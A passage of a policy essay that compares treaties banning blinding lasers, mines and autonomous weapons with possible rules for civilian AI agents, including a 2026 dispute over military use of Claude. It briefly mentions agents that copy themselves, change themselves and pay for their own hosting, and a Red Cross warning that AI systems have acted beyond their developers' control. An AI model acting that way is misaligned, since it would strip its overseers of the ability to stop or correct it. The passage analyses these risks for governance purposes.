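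The laser ban suggests that a ban is easiest when it covers something narrow that nobody yet depends on. A willing majority can also act without the great powers, as the mine treaty suggests, though some members will leave once they feel threatened. States made the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs outside the Convention too, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons now talk of making a treaty the same way. Diplomats were already warning in 2021 that such a treaty would be of little use if the countries that make the weapons stayed out, according to *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021). The mine treaty shows that they were too pessimistic, since it reduced production and trade even without the largest military powers. But an army could give up mines without losing a war, and governments may not believe the same of autonomous drones.

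### When a developer refused

In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, tried to set its own limits on how the American military could use its model, Claude. Military staff already used Claude on classified networks for intelligence analysis and planning. The Department of Defense wanted terms that allowed every lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

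In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said that the best current models were not reliable enough to run weapons that take people out of the decision entirely. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that he had offered to work with the department on making them reliable. His objection was about reliability, so it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, unlike the argument that no machine should decide to kill.

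On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with his department, which Altman said preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

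The refusal kept Anthropic from signing terms it objected to, and it may have helped OpenAI get some limits into its own contract. But the department still had a model to use, and Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in the war against Iran. This can be consistent with Anthropic's exceptions if people approve the targets, but outsiders can't check how carefully they do so. Antena 3 reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that war, or one every minute and a half on average. Many officers can share the work of approving targets, but a developer that refuses only *fully* autonomous weapons still depends on its customer to keep human approval from becoming a formality.

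A developer that refuses to build a civilian agent usually risks only losing the customer, because few customers can punish it as a government can. But the customer can easily go to another developer, so one company's refusal won't have much effect without a law that binds other developers too.

### What carries over to civilian agents

The clearest lesson is that a technology is easier to ban before industries depend on it. Coding agents are already in daily use, so a treaty against them would face more resistance than the mine treaty did. An agent that copies itself, changes itself and pays its own hosting bills is more like a blinding laser, because it is a narrow target and no industry depends on it. Governments could still prohibit it with little disruption, but that may not last, since developers keep improving the skills that such an agent would need. ABC Color quotes a similar warning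 from the Red Cross about weapons, that there is no time to lose because AI systems have shown that they can act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

Definitions are likely to cause the same trouble for AI agents. A ban based on an agent's technical features will either cover products that people want to keep or be narrowed until it covers nothing anyone would build. A rule that requires a person to keep control avoids this, but it has to specify what the person must be able to do and how quickly. Compliance is easier to check for civilian agents than for weapons, because an inspector can time how long a company takes to stop its agent, whereas no army will let a rival inspect its drones during a war.

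The veto matters for any agreement that needs both the United States and China. At the G20, one government could weaken Burnham's proposal overnight, as Russia weakened the text in Geneva. But willing countries that go ahead without the others should have more success with agents than with weapons. A country outside a weapons treaty can still arm its own forces, whereas a company that wants to sell agents in Europe has to follow European rules, wherever it trained the model. This market pressure wouldn't reach agents that a company runs only on its own premises, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, or people who download a scaffold and run it at home.

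The comparison between autonomous weapons and AI agents is weakest on who can make them. Governments buy most weapons and few companies supply them, while a great many people can build an agent. But that difference is shrinking. Mother Jones quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute as saying that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or make autonomous weapons easily.

Campaigners against mines could show the public people who had lost their legs. The harm an agent does is usually harder to see, because it may consist of many small wrong payments or a stolen password that nobody has noticed yet. A campaign about agents would probably need mandatory incident reports to make this harm visible to the public, as photographs did for mine injuries.

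The idea most worth borrowing is to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. The UN and the Red Cross want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits on their targets and on how long and where they operate. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Geneva conference, said the next two years of work would sort weapons into prohibited and regulated groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

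For agents, the prohibited group could contain those that nobody can stop. The rest would have spending caps, restricted access and a maximum running time, much like the military limits on area and duration. The ban on unpredictable weapons would not transfer well. Nobody can predict exactly which steps a language model will take, so the same rule would ban nearly every agent, including one that only drafts letters. Unpredictability is a good reason to prohibit a missile because nobody can undo its mistakes, so for agents the rule should apply only to actions that are irreversible and serious.

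Rules for the regulated group would also take more work to write. Weapons rules can build on the law of war, which already requires commanders to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Several governments in Geneva argued that this law was enough by itself. No single body of law covers civilian agents in this way, and contract law, data protection and product liability each cover only some of the harm. But courts and regulators can enforce those laws by ordering a company to pay or to stop, a remedy that victims of drone strikes seldom have.
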